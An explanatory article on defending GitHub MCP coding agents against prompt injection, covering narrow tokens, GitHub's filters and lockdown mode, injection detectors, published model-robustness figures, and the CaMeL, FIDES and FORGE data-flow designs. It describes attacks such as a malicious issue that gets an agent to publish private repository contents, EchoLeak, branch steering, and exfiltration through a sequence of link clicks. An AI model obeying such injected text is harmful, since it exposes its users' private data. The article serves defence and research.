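The documentation Snyk published for Agent Scan in 2026 does not mention MCP-Scan's runtime proxy and lists only the commands `scan`, `inspect` and `help`. Agent Scan also has a background mode that repeats the scan at regular intervals and reports the results to a company's security team, but this mode does not monitor traffic between agents and servers. Agent Scan still checks for toxic flows.

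In March 2026, Snyk announced Agent Guard, a separate product for real-time enforcement that was then in private preview, according to Clauday's *Snyk Launches Agent Security*. Going by the documentation, a user who moves from MCP-Scan to Agent Scan keeps the warnings about dangerous combinations but loses the component that could read a malicious issue or ticket before it reached the model.

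## Limiting what agents can read, reach and send

A warning about a dangerous combination of tools does not remove the combination. Making the agent safer requires reducing its access, keeping hostile text away from the model, or controlling where data can go once the model has seen it. GitHub, model developers and academic researchers have tried all three approaches, but most of the remedies prevent the agent from doing some of the work that made it useful.

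### Narrow tokens and fewer tools

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. On GitHub, the simplest way to do this is with a fine-grained token, which covers only the repositories the user selects and has separate read and write permissions.

A token that covered only `pacman` would have stopped the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration. The agent would still have read the malicious issue and might have tried to follow its instructions, but GitHub would not have returned the private files. Such a token also works for searches and for listing the user's repositories, which the one-repository-per-session rule handles poorly. GitHub leaves out of the results any private repository that the token doesn't cover. At worst, the attacker could get the agent to open an unwanted pull request on `pacman`, which the owner can close.

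With read-only access, the agent could still read the private repositories, but it could not open the pull request that published their contents. It also could not do what the user asked, since addressing an issue usually means changing something. As with Supabase's read-only mode, the agent may still be able to send data out through other tools.

Since December 2025, GitHub has also let users choose individual tools instead of only groups of tools. Previously, a user who needed just `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read` had to load 27 tools. GitHub promotes the change mainly as saving space in the model's context. The security benefit depends on which tools remain, because `get_file_contents` alone can read every private file the token covers.

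GitHub recommends least-privileged tokens, but many users grant broad ones. Users want general agents, as Beurer-Kellner mentioned, and the way tokens work also encourages broad access. The user must choose the repositories before knowing what the task will require, and a developer with ten projects must manage several tokens or create one that covers everything. A narrow token also doesn't help when a task needs both private and public repositories. To copy a fix from a private application into a public library, the agent needs access to both, and a malicious issue in the library could then expose the application.

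### GitHub's own filters

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If an input contains a secret, such as an access token, GitHub's remote server blocks the call by default and gives the user a link to override the block. This would stop an agent from pasting a password into a public issue, but it would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a plan to move to South America don't look like credentials. GitHub acknowledges that the scan misses non-secret data and doesn't cover every channel.

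GitHub added two filters for incoming text in December. One of them, content sanitization, is on by default and removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests, so attackers have to write their instructions where a person can see them. Sanitization would not have changed Invariant Labs' issue, which was written in plain English.

Lockdown mode, which users have to turn on, hides text in public repositories from the agent if its author lacks push access (permission to change the repository's code directly). If an agent requests an outsider's issue, the server returns an error, and if it requests the comments on an issue, the server leaves out those written by outsiders. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker because the server filters text by its author's access, not its meaning.

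The original version of lockdown mode may not have stopped the demonstration, in which the agent found the malicious issue by listing all the issues in `pacman`. GitHub's announcement names the tools that lockdown mode affects, and the tool for listing issues is not among them. The documentation for GitHub's Agentic Workflows describes a broader filter that covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

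Lockdown also hides reports from outside contributors, which is why DevClass called the idea crude. These may be most of the reports a popular open-source project receives, and a maintainer who wants an agent to handle strangers' bug reports can't use lockdown. The same documentation lists jobs for which users may need to turn it off, including sorting issues, detecting spam and planning work.

Lockdown mode can also hide text written by trusted contributors. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer requested an issue from a repository they couldn't push to. The issue's author appeared to be a trusted contributor, but the server couldn't use the developer's token to look up the author's permissions, so it returned an error, which is inconvenient but safe.

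Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a more serious flaw, from 2026, in how a GitHub MCP server shared by several users checked permissions. The server stored the first user's credentials and used them for every later user's lockdown checks. It could therefore misjudge whose text to trust and pass an outsider's text to the model. If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everyone until someone restarted the server. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity.

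### Detecting injected text

A runtime detector scans tool outputs for injected instructions before they reach the model. This lets the agent keep its tools and still read bug reports from strangers, but the detector has to distinguish attacks from legitimate requests in an issue tracker.

In 2025 Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. Willison explained that the email got past Microsoft's detectors because its instructions seemed addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular filter have defeated most published filters.

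Willison objects more broadly that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security, and he has said the same of 99%. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is 40% for 10 attempts, just over half for 14 and 92% for 50. Opening 50 issues on GitHub takes little effort, although a maintainer may notice them.

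The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. Resending the same text to a deterministic detector gains nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Even after an injection gets past the detector, the model still has to follow it for the attack to succeed.

Detectors also interrupt honest work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own detector, CASCADE, on 5,000 samples. One version blocked 1.51% of benign requests and referred others to a person, interrupting 11.70% in total. It referred 68.5% of all samples, but roughly 70% of the samples were attacks, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. They also cite a set of MCP defenses by Jamshidi and colleagues that reduced task success from 93.5% to 78.4%.

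### How often current models obey

Newer models resist injected instructions much better than those of 2025. The table shows results that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder. The Gray Swan benchmark, from the security company of that name, tests models against indirect prompt injection.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
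| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters and that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give attackers a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts, but they needed 200 to reach that level. Presumably some attacks work almost immediately and others hardly ever work.

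Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark. If the benchmark hasn't changed, that implies a rate below Opus 5's 2.0%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, where software rather than the user approves actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

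Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package that steals data before testing the code. The command looks like ordinary project setup, so neither the model nor a detector has an obvious reason to refuse it.

### CaMeL

Data-flow enforcement starts from the assumption that the model may be fooled. Software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and decides whether it may go into the next tool call. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on Willison's idea of separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It works as follows:

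1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no tool outputs, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call and how data passes between them.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. Its answer becomes the value of a variable.
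4. Every value carries labels that record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

Fixing the plan in advance prevents an attacker from adding a tool call. The labels guard against an attacker changing the data in a planned call, for example by replacing the address the agent will send a file to.

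Given the request to address the issues in `pacman`, the planning model might write a program that fetches the issues, has the second model draft changes to the project's files, and opens a pull request with the result. The malicious issue would reach only the second model. That model could write nonsense into the draft, but it couldn't read the private repositories, and no step in the program reads them, so the pull request would contain nothing private.

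If the user had also asked for a README section about all their projects, the program would have a legitimate reason to read private repositories. The text from those repositories, and any draft based on it, would carry a label allowing only the user and collaborators to read it. Since anyone can read a pull request on `pacman`, a policy that compares the label with the pull request's audience would deny the call to create one containing that text, whether publishing it was the attacker's idea or the user's.

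The word "address" makes the task hard to plan, because the planning model has to write its program before it knows whether the issues concern a crash or a typo. It can write a narrow program that handles few of them, or a flexible one in which the content of the issues determines what happens next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool specified in the file, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. With policy checks turned off, two injections succeeded this way.

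Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, travel, banking and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two injections counted as successful in the original evaluation. In one, the agent made a payment by following directions in a document, a type of attack that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review that contained the text the benchmark checks for.

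The same paper reports tests of CaMeL with other models. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without that drop, so the drop may depend on a system's design as well as on the general approach.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time, so its next action can depend on what it has learned. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

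For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. A second model without tools reads the emails and answers yes or no. The planning model sees only this answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The planning model can also open a variable and read the raw text, but the whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

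In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent without policies, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES allowed 21 without policy checks and none with them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
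| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Compared with the undefended agent, however, average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 50%. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy should prevent if the file is untrusted. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

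The two designs also differ in how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

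*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns toxic flow analysis into a runtime rule. Its system, FORGE, lets an agent read any file but blocks an email if both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the context. The attack succeeded in none of five trials with this rule and in all five when the only defense was a prompt telling the model not to leak data. Five trials are few, but the result is unsurprising because the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

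### Writing the rules and attacking within them

These results assume that the labels and policies are correct. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that every attack arrived in a field labeled untrusted. A company connecting an agent to its own systems has to label fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use.

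MCP offers little help with these limits. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes a wrapper that authorizes each MCP call, points out that the protocol's authorization rules cover access to servers but don't standardize how to track where an argument came from or how to forbid a combination of tools. Somebody has to write rules for both in each application and revise them when its tools change.

Even correct rules permit some harm. An issue on `pacman` might recommend a malicious package as the fix for a crash. The rules would let the agent add that package in a pull request, because this moves public text into a public repository and exposes no private data. In FIDES, a hostile email can cause the second model to write an empty or misleading summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a subtler problem, branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which branch of a fixed plan runs, so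 an attacker can influence the outcome without adding a step.

An attacker can also combine permitted actions to send data out. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool so that the model could not put private data into a URL it had made up, but it could still follow links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. The tool allowed every click, and the sequence of clicks revealed the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

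OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which is unrelated to GitHub's, limits outbound requests more broadly. It reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode tries to stop stolen data from being sent out, but it doesn't remove the injections themselves. Willison approved because the restrictions don't rely on a model's judgment. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone, since it removes some useful functions.

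Asking the user for approval whenever a rule blocks something they want leads to approval fatigue, the tendency to confirm frequent requests without reading them. In Anthropic's study of human approval, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused, but it would still have let about one in nine through.
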